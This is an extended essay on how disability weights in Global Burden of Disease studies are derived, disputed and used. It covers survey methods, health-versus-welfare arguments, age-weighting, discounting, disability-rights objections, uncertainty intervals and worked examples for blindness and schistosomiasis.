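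Patients, health professionals and the public each have a claim to be the judge. Patients know what their condition is like, but most know only one or two conditions and so can't easily compare them with the rest of the list. Health professionals see many conditions, but they often meet patients at their worst and know less about how they live at home. The usual argument for asking the public, which both Haagsma and colleagues and Nomura and colleagues give, is that the weights guide how shared resources are allocated and so should reflect the views of the whole population. That argument supports asking the public how to divide the money, but it less clearly supports asking them what blindness is like, a factual question on which they are poorly informed. One compromise would be to tell the public how patients rate their own lives before asking for a valuation.

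The choice also affects patients' own interests. If their milder ratings replaced the public's, the weight would fall, and so would the measured benefit of preventing or curing the condition. People who had worked hard to live well with a disability would then make treating it look like worse value for money. Whether ratings shaped by adaptation should have this effect is a moral question that can't be settled by surveys.

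### Weights from reported life satisfaction

Some economists ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of asking them to value health states. They then use regression to compare people with and without a condition who are alike in age, income and other respects. Respondents don't have to imagine an illness or know that the study is about health.

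Turning the difference into a disability weight requires one more number, the score at which a life is no better than death:

W = (satisfaction without the condition − satisfaction with it) / (satisfaction without the condition − score equivalent to death)

Suppose satisfaction is 8 without a condition and 7 with it. The weight is 1/8, or 0.125, if a score of 0 is as bad as death, but 1/3 if a score of 5 is. The satisfaction data can't show which is right, so this method has the anchoring problem too. The problem doesn't affect comparisons between non-fatal conditions if their healthy comparison groups are equally satisfied, because the weights then have the same denominator.

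Depression and anxiety tend to get higher weights under this approach than they do from the public's trade-offs, while difficulty with walking or self-care tends to get lower weights. This is roughly what we would expect if people adapt better to a stable physical limitation than to an illness that directly affects their mood. The Japanese weights differ in the opposite direction, with blindness weighted above moderate depression.

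The approach has weaknesses that matter most for the conditions it moves up the ranking. Depression may lower the score partly by making people judge the same circumstances more harshly, although this is arguably part of what makes depression bad. Unhappy people may also be more likely to become depressed, in which case the regression attributes to depression some unhappiness that preceded it. People with severe dementia or profound intellectual disability often can't answer the question, and a relative who answers for them is again imagining somebody else's life. The result also measures welfare loss rather than health loss, so substituting it for a GBD weight would change what the DALY counts.

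## Philosophical arguments about what the weights measure

Since 2010, the GBD team has held that a disability weight should measure only health loss, not other losses of welfare. Some critics reply that much of what makes a disability bad has little to do with health. Others doubt that anyone can measure health loss without first deciding which losses matter most. The dispute also affects whether the DALY treats disabled people fairly, because the DALY uses the same weight to value curing a disability and saving the life of someone who has it.

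### The case for health loss

Salomon and colleagues concede that the weights of the 1990s did not clearly separate health from wellbeing. They separate the two partly because law and public policy already treat health as special. Most governments have ratified treaties that include a right to health, and 135 national constitutions contain provisions on health.

They also suspect that health loss is more universal than welfare loss. If two women each lose a leg, they lose the same amount of health, but the one with disability insurance keeps more of her income and so loses less welfare. People in different countries might therefore agree about the health loss even if the welfare loss differs. Salomon and colleagues call this a reasonable hypothesis and say there is little evidence to test it.

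The legal argument is fairly weak. When two treatments are equally effective, a ministry could prefer the one that lets more patients return to work and still respect everyone's right to health. A better argument is that a broad measure can favour the rich. If lost earnings were included, a surgeon's broken hand would count as a greater loss than a cleaner's. In *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, the philosopher Schroeder quotes Murray's 1996 rule that age and sex should be the only non-health characteristics to affect the burden of a person's condition. Murray wrote that this gave DALYs an "egalitarian flavor".

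The narrow definition also leaves out harms that nearly everyone would want to count somewhere. A healthy person imprisoned for ten years accrues no DALYs unless captivity makes her ill. *Health and happiness research topics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the neglect of consequences outside health among five problems with DALYs and QALYs.

### Blindness and the word "healthier"

The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.195 in the 2010 edition. Braithwaite, Taylor and colleagues consider several explanations in *Does blindness count?* and think the most important is that respondents had begun to rate health instead of disability. They write that blind people often say they are not sick and just can't see.

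The introduction to the GBD surveys, which Braithwaite and colleagues reproduce, defined the healthier person as the one with "fewer physical or mental limitations" on what they can do in life. By that definition, blindness should count as a serious loss of health, since its description mentions great difficulty going outside without help. But respondents heard the definition only once, at the start. After each pair of descriptions, the question was just who was healthier overall, and people may have gone back to the everyday meaning of "healthier".

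Braithwaite and colleagues list eight estimates of the weight for blindness. The five older studies asked about disability and produced weights between 0.36 and 0.60, while the three newer ones asked about health and produced weights between 0.17 and 0.20. This gap is weaker support for their explanation than it appears, because four of the older studies relied entirely on experts and the newer ones surveyed the public. The newer studies also aren't independent, since the GBD 2013 set pools the respondents of the other two. The remaining older study, from Burkina Faso, is more informative because most of its respondents were lay people and its weight was still 0.36, although it was small and used a different valuation method.

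The 2019 Japanese survey is evidence against this explanation. Its respondents also judged who was healthier, but they gave blindness a weight of 0.427, so the question alone doesn't force a low weight. Perhaps the Japanese word for "healthy" covers more than the English one, or perhaps people in Japan see blindness as a greater loss.

In *Disability weights in the global burden of disease 2010 study*, Voigt and King (2014) also criticise the new question, arguing that asking who is healthier misses what makes a disability bad. Someone who goes blind may lose her job, her independence and many of the things she enjoyed, and none of these losses is obviously a symptom. The GBD team can answer that these are losses of welfare, which other measures should count. That answer is consistent, but a funder who uses only DALYs will then not count them.

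The boundary between health and welfare is also hard to apply consistently. Salomon and colleagues listed support networks among the things that affect welfare more than health, yet the large rise in the weight for deafness in 2013 came from adding social difficulties to its description. Isolation should have been left out of that description if it is part of welfare, and added to the descriptions of other isolating conditions if it is part of health. WHO's definition of health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being" would cover isolation and much else.

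Schroeder compares having paraplegia in a mountainous country without wheelchair access and in a city full of ramps and lifts. The GBD gives paraplegia the same weight in both places, so building ramps averts no DALYs, however many people can now get to work. Murray defended uniform weights as egalitarian. It isn't clear that they are, because a higher weight where paraplegia limits people more would make preventing it count for more in the mountainous country than in the city.

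### Whether there is an amount of health to measure

The GBD team holds that its weights represent amounts of health, roughly as kilograms represent amounts of mass. This claim was new. Turner and colleagues describe the 1996 weights as society's judgements about the value of averting each disease, so a person could accept those weights without believing that health comes in amounts.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects the new claim in *Valuing Health* (2015). According to Schroeder, who finds the argument persuasive, Hausman concludes that health cannot be quantified in the way the team supposes, because it has many dimensions. A person who is deaf is healthier than one who is deaf and has also lost a leg, because the second has an additional loss. People cannot rank deafness against the loss of a leg this way. To say which is worse, they have to make a value judgement about whether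 hearing or walking matters more.

The team's reply starts from the fact that people readily say someone with a mild cold is healthier than someone in bed with pneumonia. The surveys are meant to measure how much healthier. But the patient with pneumonia is worse off in nearly every respect, so this comparison requires hardly any weighing of one dimension of health against another, while most of the pairs in the surveys do require it. The instruction to look for "fewer" limitations does not avoid the problem, because counting limitations would make a stiff finger and a stiff toe together worse than blindness.

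Agreement between respondents can't refute Hausman either. If people in Peru and Tanzania both rank deafness below depression, they may be detecting the same amounts of health, or they may care about the same things. The title of Salomon and colleagues' 2012 paper refers to "common values", which fits the second reading better.

Some researchers accept that the weights contain values but say that these are the public's values, which they merely report. The philosopher John Broome criticised this defence in a 2008 essay. Researchers still decide what to ask, whom to ask and how to describe each condition. Schroeder gives valuation methods as an example. Answers to a standard gamble depend partly on how people feel about risk, answers to a time trade-off on how they feel about waiting, and answers to a person trade-off on how they think benefits should be shared. Someone who picks one method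 because it is best for allocating resources is judging which of these attitudes should count.

### Age-weighting and discounting

Two other value judgements in the original DALY were easier to see. Under age-weighting, a year of healthy life counted for more at some ages than at others. The 1996 version multiplied each year lived or lost at age x by:

0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The age weight is 0 at birth and about 0.7 at age 5, peaks at 1.5 at age 25, and falls back to 0.7 at age 70. Schroeder points out that the 28 million lost years that the first GBD attributed to malaria were weighted years, so the figure differed from the actual number of years lost.

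Murray and Acharya defended age weights by arguing that the wellbeing of some age groups is "instrumental in making society flourish". Young adults raise children and support their parents, so their illness harms other people too. But by the same reasoning, a year of a nurse's life should count for more than a year for someone who lives alone on an inheritance, and Murray had ruled out such distinctions.

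*Environmental Burden of Disease in Europe* gives the common objection that age weights value the lives of children and the elderly below other lives. The objection is right about the old and about illnesses that children recover from, but not about deaths in childhood. A child who dies at 5 also loses her years as a young adult, so if she would have lived to 85, age-weighting turns 80 lost years into about 87. For somebody who dies at 65, it turns 20 lost years into about 12.

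Discounting gives less weight to health in the future. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* explains that at the usual rate of 3% a year, a healthy year gained in ten years' time counts 26% less than one gained now. A year gained in 50 years' time counts less than a quarter as much. Vaccinating a baby against a virus that causes liver cancer in middle age therefore looks far less valuable than treating an adult today.

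Murray's main reason for discounting was that, without it, people alive now might have to make excessive sacrifices for future generations. Suppose a fund can either buy healthy years now or invest its money at 3%, which doubles it in 24 years. If the price of a healthy year stays the same and future years count fully, the fund should wait. The same reasoning applies 24 years later, so the fund should never spend. Discounting health at 3% removes the advantage of waiting. But never spending is absurd only if people alive today have a claim on the money, and one could defend that claim directly without treating a later generation's health as less important.

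In *Disability-adjusted life years: a critical review* (1997), Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson found the implications of age-weighting and discounting unacceptable. They also argued that measuring ill health and allocating resources are different tasks that require different information. Early GBD publications gave results with and without the two adjustments, according to *A scoping review of burden of disease studies estimating disability-adjusted life years*, so readers who objected to them could use the unadjusted figures. When the GBD team dropped both adjustments in 2010, it described the DALY as a "strict summary measure of population health".

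### The values that remained after 2010

Removing age-weighting and time discounting encouraged GBD researchers to treat the DALY as mainly descriptive. *The Devils in the DALY* (2020) argues that it remains largely evaluative, meaning that it still expresses how good or bad things are. A death rate is descriptive, since people can agree on the number of deaths without agreeing on how bad each one is. But a DALY total adds deaths to years of blindness, which requires a judgment about how bad each is compared with the other.

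Adding the harms of illness and death together requires a view about how bad death is compared with illness. In *The disvalue of death in the global burden of disease*, Solberg, Norheim and Barra (2018) describe the idea that it makes sense to add the two as the DALY's "paramount assumption". People experience the years they spend in pain but not the years they lose to death, so examining patients cannot reveal how many years of pain equal one lost year. The GBD takes that ratio from the answers to the population health equivalence questions.

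Schroeder reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He calls a measure value-laden only if researchers chose it, or some feature of it, because of a value judgment. Suppose an economist discounts a vaccine's benefits at 3% a year. She makes a value choice if she does so because she thinks people have stronger obligations to their contemporaries, but not if she does so because she estimates a 3% chance each year that somebody will invent a cheap cure, which is a factual belief.

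Even by this strict test, Schroeder finds at least eight value choices in various editions of the GBD. Besides age-weighting, discounting and the disability weights, he examines these:

| Choice | What the GBD did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Years lost to a death | Used one standard life expectancy worldwide | A woman's death at 40 should not count for less in Kigali than in Paris |
| Men and women | First gave women 2.5 more years at birth, then used one standard for both | Society should not have lower aspirations for men's health |
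| Two conditions in one person | Added the weights in the 1990 study | Going blind should not count for less in a population with more disability |
| When to count a disability | When it began (1990 study), then while people lived with it (2010 edition) | Each was more useful for the planning the team had in mind |
| Grouping of causes | Split cancers by site | Groups should have significance for public health programmes |

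Even a choice that looks like a detail of presentation, such as how finely to divide causes of lost health, can greatly change their ranking. In the 2010 edition, lung cancer ranked higher than any other cancer but only 22nd among all causes. All cancers combined would have ranked first.

The rule for people with two conditions also affects fairness. The GBD now combines weights multiplicatively, so preventing a condition weighted 0.5 averts half a DALY a year in an otherwise healthy person but only a tenth of a DALY in someone who already has a condition weighted 0.8. Murray rejected multiplication in the 1990s for this reason, although he accepted that adding weights could produce nonsensical totals above 1.

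Schroeder's test is useful for judging how scientists behave, since people who worry about values in science often worry about scientists' motives. It is less useful to a funder. By this test, the current disability weights might not be value-laden, because the team sincerely set out to measure an amount of health, even if Hausman is right that there is no such amount. But the funder's budget depends on the weights, and the team's sincerity doesn't change how many years of blindness they equate with a death. Weissglass, Greig and colleagues take a broader view that suits a funder better. In *Health Metrics and Theories of Health Value*, they argue that any health metric contains assumptions that amount to a theory of the value of health.

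Schroeder sets out two positions on who should make these choices. The first is that scientists have no special expertise in ethics, so they should leave values to officials and elected bodies. The second is that values have to enter the calculation as numbers if anyone is to apply them consistently and check the results. He leans towards the second without arguing for it, and says that people who want a value-free DALY would also have to give up the standard life expectancy and rethink the disability weights.

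If researchers publish results under several assumptions, readers can partly avoid deciding which assumption is right. That worked for age-weighting and discounting, which an analyst can switch on or off in a spreadsheet. It is much harder for the choice between measuring health and measuring welfare, because the GBD researchers never asked respondents about welfare.

### The objection from disability rights

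Disability-rights critics object that the DALY assigns less value to saving a disabled person's life. If a condition has a weight of 0.4, adding a year to the life of someone who has it counts as 0.6 of a year. Lowering the weight would reduce this gap, but it would also reduce the measured benefit of preventing or treating the condition. With a weight of 0.02, the added year counts as 0.98, but funders have little reason to prevent or treat the condition, because curing it for 50 years counts only as much as adding one year of healthy life.

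No weight avoids both problems. A year of life with the condition is worth 1 − W and a year of cure is worth W, so the two always add up to 1. The history of the weight for blindness shows the effect:

| Weight for blindness | Value of adding a year to a blind person's life | Value of curing blindness for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (1996) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.338 (WHO) | 0.662 | 0.338 |
| 0.187 (GBD 2013) | 0.813 | 0.187 |

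The disability weight for blindness fell between 1996 and 2013. Measured in DALYs, this doubled the value of saving a blind person's life and cut the value of curing blindness by more than two thirds. The change is good for a blind man who has a heart attack but bad for a woman who needs a cataract operation. Braithwaite and colleagues are concerned with patients like her, so they treat the lower weight as a downgrading of blindness. An advocate concerned mainly with emergency treatment for blind people could welcome it.

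Esposito and Hassoun describe a case in which a funder can afford to treat only one of two people. One is already disabled and will die of a heart attack without treatment. The other is healthy, but without treatment a stroke will leave them with a disability weighted 0.7. Treating the heart attack averts 8 DALYs and preventing the disability averts 14, so a funder who aims to avert the most DALYs lets the disabled person die. Esposito and Hassoun compare this to the cliff from which the Spartans are supposed to have thrown weak infants. Many people think saving a life should come before improving someone's health, regardless of the health of the person whose life is at risk.

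#### Burden estimates and cost-effectiveness

The objection applies mainly to a use of the DALY other than burden estimation. In a burden estimate, the years of life lost (YLL) to a death depend only on the person's age, so a blind woman's death at 40 adds as many YLL as a sighted woman's at the same age. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* explains that the DALY total measures the gap between a population's health and an ideal in which everyone lives into old age in full health. That ideal is the same whatever the health of the people who died.

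A cost-effectiveness analysis may also subtract the future years lived with disability (YLD) of the people a programme saves, which lowers the calculated value of saving disabled people. An analyst who counts only deaths averted does not subtract these years.

Esposito and Hassoun's figures would follow if both people had 20 years left to live and the first already had a disability weighted 0.6. A burden estimate would then record 20 DALYs for the first person's death from the heart attack and 14 for the stroke. The cost-effectiveness calculation reduces the 20 to 8, which reverses the order.

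Similarly, an analyst may replace the standard life expectancy with local ones to predict how long the people a programme saves will live. Saving a woman in Paris then averts more DALYs than saving one in Kigali, the result Murray designed the burden estimates to avoid.

#### Separating measurement from allocation

One reply to the disability-rights objection is that the DALY only measures health, and that how to share resources is a further question. Schroeder compares this to measuring the floor area of several flats. Someone who does this isn't claiming that a square foot of cupboard is as good as a square foot of kitchen. She would be committed to something like that only if she chose her flat by floor area alone.

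A burden estimate, such as a table of DALYs by cause, doesn't imply that funding should be divided according to the totals, since a disease can cause a large burden and have no effective treatment. *Out of Alignment?* (Voigt and King 2017) questions studies that criticize global health funding for not matching the GBD's figures.

The reply is weaker for cost per DALY averted, which analysts usually calculate to help compare programmes. Braithwaite and colleagues note that several organisations recommend DALYs averted as a bottom-line measure for setting priorities. In Schroeder's analogy, this is like choosing a flat by its floor area. The GBD team has also designed parts of its measure with decisions in mind. For example, it grouped diseases by their significance for programmes.

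A funder can still adjust for fairness separately. Curing one person of a condition weighted 0.4 averts as many DALYs a year as curing four people of conditions weighted 0.1, but many people think curing the one person is more urgent. A funder who acts on that view has to decide how much more urgent it is, instead of leaving that value judgement to the designers of the measure. This is probably the better arrangement for a public body that answers to voters, provided its staff realise they have a judgement to make.

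#### Counting every added year equally

Another reply is to stop adjusting added years of life for disability. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses the value of medicines, does this with its equal value of life years (evLY) measure. Every year that a treatment adds to a patient's life counts as 0.851, the average health of the US population on the QALY scale, whatever the patient's condition. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs. A drug that gives ten more years to patients whose health is at 0.6 scores 8.51 evLYs, compared with 6 QALYs.

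Applied to DALYs, the idea would count each year of life saved as a full year. Treating the heart attack in Esposito and Hassoun's case would then avert 20 DALYs, so the funder would treat it first. But the measure doesn't always give priority to saving lives. If the stroke threatened two healthy people instead of one, preventing it would avert 28 DALYs, and the funder would put the stroke first.

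Equal counting also has odd results. Two drugs that add the same number of years score the same for those years even if one leaves patients in constant pain. The value of helping one person can also depend on whether the help comes as one treatment or two. Suppose a surgeon saves a man with a disability weighted 0.4, and a second treatment then cures the disability. Saving him counts as 1 for each year and the cure adds 0.4, for a total of 1.4 for every year he lives in full health. A single treatment that did both would count as only 1.

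People who support equal counting can accept this. They may hold that the man had one claim to be rescued and another to be cured, and that the strengths of such claims need not add up the way amounts of health do. In the 1990s, Arnesen and Nord objected to forced consistency on much the same grounds. But anyone who takes this view gives up the idea that a single unit can record all the good that health care does. The institute reports evLYs and QALYs side by side so that readers can see where they differ, but readers still have to choose between them when the two measures rank treatments differently.

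### What more data could settle

A fairly simple experiment could show whether the word "healthier" lowers the weight for blindness. Researchers could give everyone the same descriptions and randomly vary the question. One group would say who is healthier, as in the GBD. A second would say who has fewer limitations, with the definition repeated for every pair, and a third would say whose life is going worse. If blindness got a much higher weight from the second group than from the first, Braithwaite and colleagues would be right that respondents had been thinking about illness.

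Running the same experiment in several countries would test whether health loss is more universal than welfare loss. If it is, answers about health should vary less between countries than answers about whose life is going worse. Other surveys could measure how much ramps, hearing aids or sign-language teaching reduce people's reported limitations, which would show how much variation a uniform weight leaves out.

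None of this would establish whether a funder should pay for health or for welfare, or whether future health matters less than present health. Economists can estimate the chance that a new cure will make a vaccine unnecessary, but they cannot determine what one generation owes another.

Surveys could also show whether the public thinks a disabled person's extra year of life should count in full. The result would matter to an elected government, but it could not establish that the majority is right. Disabled people who claim an equal right to rescue don't usually think the claim depends on how many others agree.

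## How far uncertain weights change the ranking of programmes

A funder who doesn't know which disability weight is right can still choose between two programmes if one ranks higher under every proposed weight. In other cases, the ranking depends on which weight is used. The published uncertainty intervals are a poor guide to which case applies, because later and rival weights have often fallen outside them.

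### How the GBD calculates its intervals

The GBD calculates each total many times over. For the 2023 edition, described in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, the researchers produced 250 versions of every estimate, which they call draws. Each draw combines one plausible value for how common a condition is with one plausible value for its weight:

YLD in one draw = prevalence in that draw × weight in that draw

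Adding the years of life lost gives a DALY total for each draw. The published estimate is the mean of the 250 totals, and the 95% interval leaves out about six totals at each end. The 2021 edition used 500 draws, but the team halved the number to save computing time after simulations showed that this barely affected the results.

When two quantities with independent errors are multiplied, the larger percentage error accounts for most of the error in the product. If the weight could be wrong by 35% and the prevalence by 10%, their product could be wrong by about √(0.35² + 0.10²), or 36%, so better data on prevalence would barely narrow the interval. The weights add little uncertainty for causes whose burden comes mostly from deaths. In the 2023 edition, the interval for ischaemic heart disease extends about 9% either side of 193 million DALYs. For diabetes, which causes a larger share of its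 burden through illness, it extends 17% to 19% either side of 90 million, although uncertain prevalence probably contributes to the wider interval too.

Errors in different weights are correlated, because the answers that anchor the scale tend to push many weights up or down together. A draw with a high weight for blindness will usually have a high one for deafness. Two programmes against non-fatal conditions may therefore have overlapping intervals even though one ranks higher in nearly every draw, which a draw-by-draw comparison would show. The correlation doesn't make a comparison between preventing blindness and saving lives more certain, because an error in the anchor affects only the blindness programme.

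Every draw also uses the same lay descriptions, the same method of anchoring and the same definition of health loss. The draws therefore reflect sampling error in the anchoring answers, but not how the weights might have differed if the researchers had asked a different question or asked other people. *Accounting for model uncertainty in estimating global burden of disease* concludes that sampling error explains only part of the uncertainty in a modelled estimate, and that analysts should also report the part that comes from their choice of model. *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses for Burden of Disease and Risk Factor Estimates* (2006), a chapter by Mathers and colleagues, says that intervals should ideally cover all sources of uncertainty, and lists value choices among the reasons burden estimates are more uncertain than ordinary epidemiological results.

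An uncertainty interval can account for problems with wording more easily than for disagreements about values. How isolated deaf people are is a factual question, so an analyst could reasonably widen the interval to allow for a description that left isolation out. But to put health loss and welfare loss into one interval, she would have to give each a probability of being the right thing to measure. A funder who wants to improve health needs a different number from one who wants to improve welfare, and a wider interval around a compromise helps neither. For choices of this kind, repeating the whole calculation with each set of weights is more informative.

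### Blindness prevention against saving lives

Suppose programmes A and B cost the same. A prevents 1,000 person-years of blindness, and B prevents 200 years of life lost. If W is the disability weight for blindness, A averts 1,000 × W DALYs and B averts 200, so the two tie when W is 0.2.

| Weight for blindness | DALYs averted by A | DALYs averted by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.132 (lower end of the GBD 2010 interval) | 132 | 200 |
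| 0.195 (GBD 2010) | 195 | 200 |
| 0.272 (upper end of the GBD 2010 interval) | 272 | 200 |
| 0.338 (WHO, 2013) | 338 | 200 |
| 0.60 (before 2010) | 600 | 200 |

With the 2010 weight, the programmes are nearly equal. Judging from the shape of the interval, A would avert more DALYs than B in a little over 40% of draws, so a funder might reasonably choose either. With WHO's weight, A averts 69% more than B, and with the older weight it averts three times as much. Both of these weights lie outside the interval, within which A would avert at most 272 DALYs.

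B's total also depends on a value choice, which is the life table used to count lost years. Suppose B prevents three deaths among people aged 20 to 24. According to Mathers and Stevens, each death counts as 63.9 lost years under the GBD 2010 life table and 69.6 under WHO's, because WHO used the life expectancy it projects for the longest-lived countries in 2050. B therefore averts 192 DALYs under the first table and 209 under the second, while A averts 195. Changing the life table can reverse a ranking this close, but it changes B's total by only 9%, whereas the choice of blindness weight can triple A's.

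If the two programmes differ in cost, the tie moves to another weight:

break-even weight = years of life B saves per dollar ÷ person-years of blindness A prevents per dollar

| Cost of A relative to B | Break-even weight | Weights that favour A |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.067 | 0.195, 0.338 and 0.60 |
| The same | 0.20 | 0.338 and 0.60 |
| Twice as much | 0.40 | 0.60 only |
| Five times as much | 1.00 | None |

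A funder can use the break-even weight to check whether the dispute matters to a particular decision. If A costs a third as much as B, the funder can ignore the dispute. If A costs twice as much as B, the 2010 weight and WHO's weight give the same ranking, but the older weight would reverse it.

Surveys since 2010 have produced blindness weights from 0.145 in the Netherlands to 0.708 in South Korea, a range of about five to one. If one of the programmes averts more than five times as many DALYs per dollar as the other at any one of these weights, it ranks higher at all of them. A smaller lead may not hold, depending on where in the range the break-even weight falls.

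### Later and rival weights against published intervals

Blindness could be an atypical example. Salomon and colleagues published intervals for all 220 health states in the GBD 2010, which allow a wider test, as do some later intervals. The table shows how many weights from another source fall outside these intervals.

| Weights tested | Intervals | Outside | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European surveys, 2013 | GBD 2010 | 31 of 172 | Mainly the respondents |
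| Dutch survey, 2023 | European, 2013 | 76 of 140 | Respondents and some descriptions |
| Cape Town survey | GBD 2010 | About 38 of 51 | Respondents and setting |
| Drug dependence with the drug's name masked | GBD 2010 | 2 of 4 | Description |
| GBD 2013 states with an added consequence | GBD 2010 | 5 of 5 | Mainly the description |
| WHO's predictions for "non-health" states | GBD 2010 | 26 of 32 | What the weight measures, and some descriptions |
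| Pre-2010 weights for the same kind of state | GBD 2010 | 17 of 20 | Nearly everything |

Because a second survey has sampling error of its own, more than 5% of its estimates should fall outside the first survey's 95% intervals. If the two surveys are equally imprecise, about 17% will fall outside by chance, so the European share of 18% is not alarming. But the European weights should have agreed better than chance, because Haagsma and colleagues had fitted them to the 2010 weights, which removed most of the disagreement about anchoring.

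The 2010 intervals also fit the GBD 2013 weights well where the descriptions stayed the same. Most of these weights changed by less than 20%, and almost every interval is wide enough to contain a change of that size. The test is lenient, though, because the 2013 set reuses the 2010 answers.

The earlier intervals contained the new weights much less often where the description of the state had changed. In the set that Salomon published for the GBD 2013, the weights for all five states in the table (severe and complete hearing loss, treated and untreated paraplegia, and treated quadriplegia) rose above their earlier intervals. The new weight for complete hearing loss was about four times the upper end of its interval. The weights for moderate hearing loss and profound intellectual disability, whose descriptions changed only for consistency, stayed inside their intervals. When the researchers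 masked the names of drugs, the weights for heroin and cannabis fell below their intervals, but those for cocaine and amphetamines did not. The weight for amphetamines fell by nearly a third but stayed inside its interval because the interval was so wide (0.215 to 0.525).

Among the larger comparisons, WHO's predictions fell outside the intervals most often, but they aren't a fair sample because WHO's team picked states it suspected were undervalued. The 26 misses also have different causes, including omissions from the descriptions, as with eight levels of hearing loss, and disagreement about what counts as health, as with four levels of intellectual disability. For profound intellectual disability, WHO's weight of 0.444 is twice the upper end of the interval.

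The narrow European intervals and the problems with the Cape Town survey probably inflate the Dutch and South African counts too. Even so, it is fairly clear overall that the intervals are a reasonable guide to how much a weight would change if researchers asked similar people the same questions, and a much poorer one to how much it would change if they revised a description or measured something else.

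### Swapping weights within one burden estimate

To find out how much the choice of weights affects a burden estimate, an analyst has to change the weights and leave everything else alone. Mathers and Stevens did this for vision and hearing loss in 2011. They multiplied WHO's prevalence estimates first by the GBD 2010 weights and then by WHO's own, and adjusted both sets of results for people with several conditions:

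| Cause | Million YLD, GBD 2010 weights | Million YLD, WHO weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive errors | 6.6 | 13.4 | 104% |
| Cataracts | 3.7 | 7.0 | 90% |
| Glaucoma | 0.65 | 1.21 | 87% |
| Trachoma | 0.16 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Middle-ear infection | 1.6 | 2.0 | 30% |
| Other hearing loss | 11.5 | 21.4 | 86% |

The eye diseases keep the same order because their burdens all roughly double. A health ministry that has already set aside money for eye disease could use either set of weights to compare cataracts with trachoma, but one choosing between eye disease and, for example, asthma would get very different answers from the two sets. The burden of middle-ear infection rises by much less than that of other hearing loss, presumably because middle-ear infection causes more of the mild cases, whose weights WHO changed least.

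The disagreement about weights matters far more here than the disagreement about how many people are affected. Before the adjustment for multiple conditions, replacing the GBD's prevalence figures with WHO's lowered the burden of vision loss by 9%, from 19.9 million to 18.0 million YLD. Replacing the weights then raised it by 96%, to 35.4 million. (The text of WHO's paper compares the unadjusted 18.0 million with an adjusted total of 31.4 million, which makes the effect of the weights look smaller than it is.)

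The effects on ranking are large too. WHO listed "other hearing loss", which includes loss from old age and noise, as the seventh leading cause of years lived with disability in 2011. With the GBD 2010 weights and every other cause left as it was, it would have ranked nineteenth. Refractive errors would have dropped out of the top 20. Neither condition comes close to the top 20 causes of DALYs under either set of weights, because diseases that kill dominate that list, so someone who read only that list would not see the change.

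The change was even larger for some conditions. WHO's weights increased the burden of infertility 4.7-fold and the average weight for intellectual disability about 3.5-fold. They multiplied the burden of Down's syndrome by 2.3 among people under 50 but by only 1.4 among those over 60, since intellectual disability is one of several problems the syndrome causes.

#### The mix of mild and severe cases

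Analysts can also change a condition's average weight without revaluing any health state, by changing their estimate of how many cases are severe. In GBD 2010, every description of low back pain mentions severe or constant pain. The condition's average weight was 0.131, and it ranked as the world's leading cause of years lived with disability. WHO doubted that more than 9% of the world's population had pain that bad at any one time. It used surveys from more than 60 countries to divide cases into mild, moderate and severe. It kept the GBD's weight of 0.269 for severe cases, and its average weight for the condition was 0.061.

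The GBD had applied its migraine weight of 0.433 to every attack. WHO assumed that half of attacks were only moderate, which lowered the average weight to 0.35. WHO also cut the average weight for eczema from 0.039 to 0.004. Its changes to skin disease as a whole, which included leaving out acne and one form of hair loss, reduced the burden from 33.7 million to 15.1 million YLD.

These revisions can change a ranking as much as a new valuation survey, but evidence can settle more of the disagreement because it involves factual questions, such as how many people with back pain struggle to dress themselves. WHO called its figures provisional because the GBD had not yet published the severity data it had used.

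Comparing old and new editions of a burden estimate shows the effect of the weights less clearly than changing the weights alone, because many other inputs change too. When WHO recalculated its estimates for 2004 with its new methods, the burden of vision and hearing disorders fell from 186 million DALYs to 48 million, and that of musculoskeletal disorders rose from 37 million to 95 million, with the same life table used for both versions. Vision and hearing disorders went from about four fifths of the burden of all cancers to less than a quarter. The new weights must explain some of this, but WHO had also revised its prevalence data and begun to adjust for people with several conditions.

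#### Few published sensitivity analyses

Analysts can swap weights with little more than a spreadsheet, yet in 2002 Fox-Rushby found that few who used DALYs reported their assumptions or tested how much these affected the results. Of the 16 papers on the burden of disease that she and Kara Hanson had counted from 1993 to 2000, nine did not state the assumptions behind their figures. Her first recommendation was that everyone who uses DALYs should routinely test how much their assumptions affect the results. *Can the value choices in DALYs influence global priority-setting?* raises the related question of whether people who use the figures can see what value choices went into them.

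A cost per DALY can completely hide the disability weight used to calculate it. If a programme spent a hypothetical $100 to prevent a year of blindness, its cost per DALY averted would be $513 with the GBD 2010 weight, $296 with WHO's and $167 with the older one. Readers can't convert the final figure to another weight unless the analyst also reports more detail, such as the cost per person-year of blindness prevented.

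### The dispute over schistosomiasis

Schistosomiasis is a chronic infection with parasitic worms that people catch from fresh water. WHO's burden estimates gave it a weight of about 0.005, so 200 years of infection counted the same as one lost year of life. In *Reassessment of the cost of chronic helmintic infection* (2005), Charles King and two colleagues pooled data from 135 studies and found that infected people had more anaemia, chronic pain, diarrhoea and undernutrition than others, and tolerated exercise less well. They concluded that infection caused a disability of 2% to 15%, or 4 to 30 times the official weight.

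A programme that prevents 10,000 person-years of infection averts 50 DALYs with the official weight and between 200 and 1,500 with King's range. If it cost the same as programme B, which averts 200, it would rank well below B with the official weight and at least tie with B anywhere in King's range.

The two sides disagreed mainly about which problems to attribute to the worms, rather than about how bad pain or anaemia is. A weight of 0.005 is reasonable for somebody who carries a few worms and hardly notices, but much too low for somebody whose infection has made her anaemic. King's evidence shows that these problems are more common in infected people. It is weaker evidence that infection causes them, because infected people also tend to be poorer and to have other infections. The range of 2% to 15% also came from measured effects on symptoms and functioning rather than from judgements about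 trade-offs, so King and his colleagues said that studies of patients' preferences would have to confirm it.

The GBD 2010 dealt with part of this problem by giving anaemia its own health states and dividing cases among their causes, including schistosomiasis. The weights are 0.005 for mild anaemia, 0.058 for moderate and 0.164 for severe, so an infected person with moderate anaemia counts for more than ten times as much as one with mild anaemia. Analysts still have to estimate how much anaemia the worms cause. Trials of deworming can provide evidence on that, but no trial could have shown whether a single weight for "schistosomiasis" was right.

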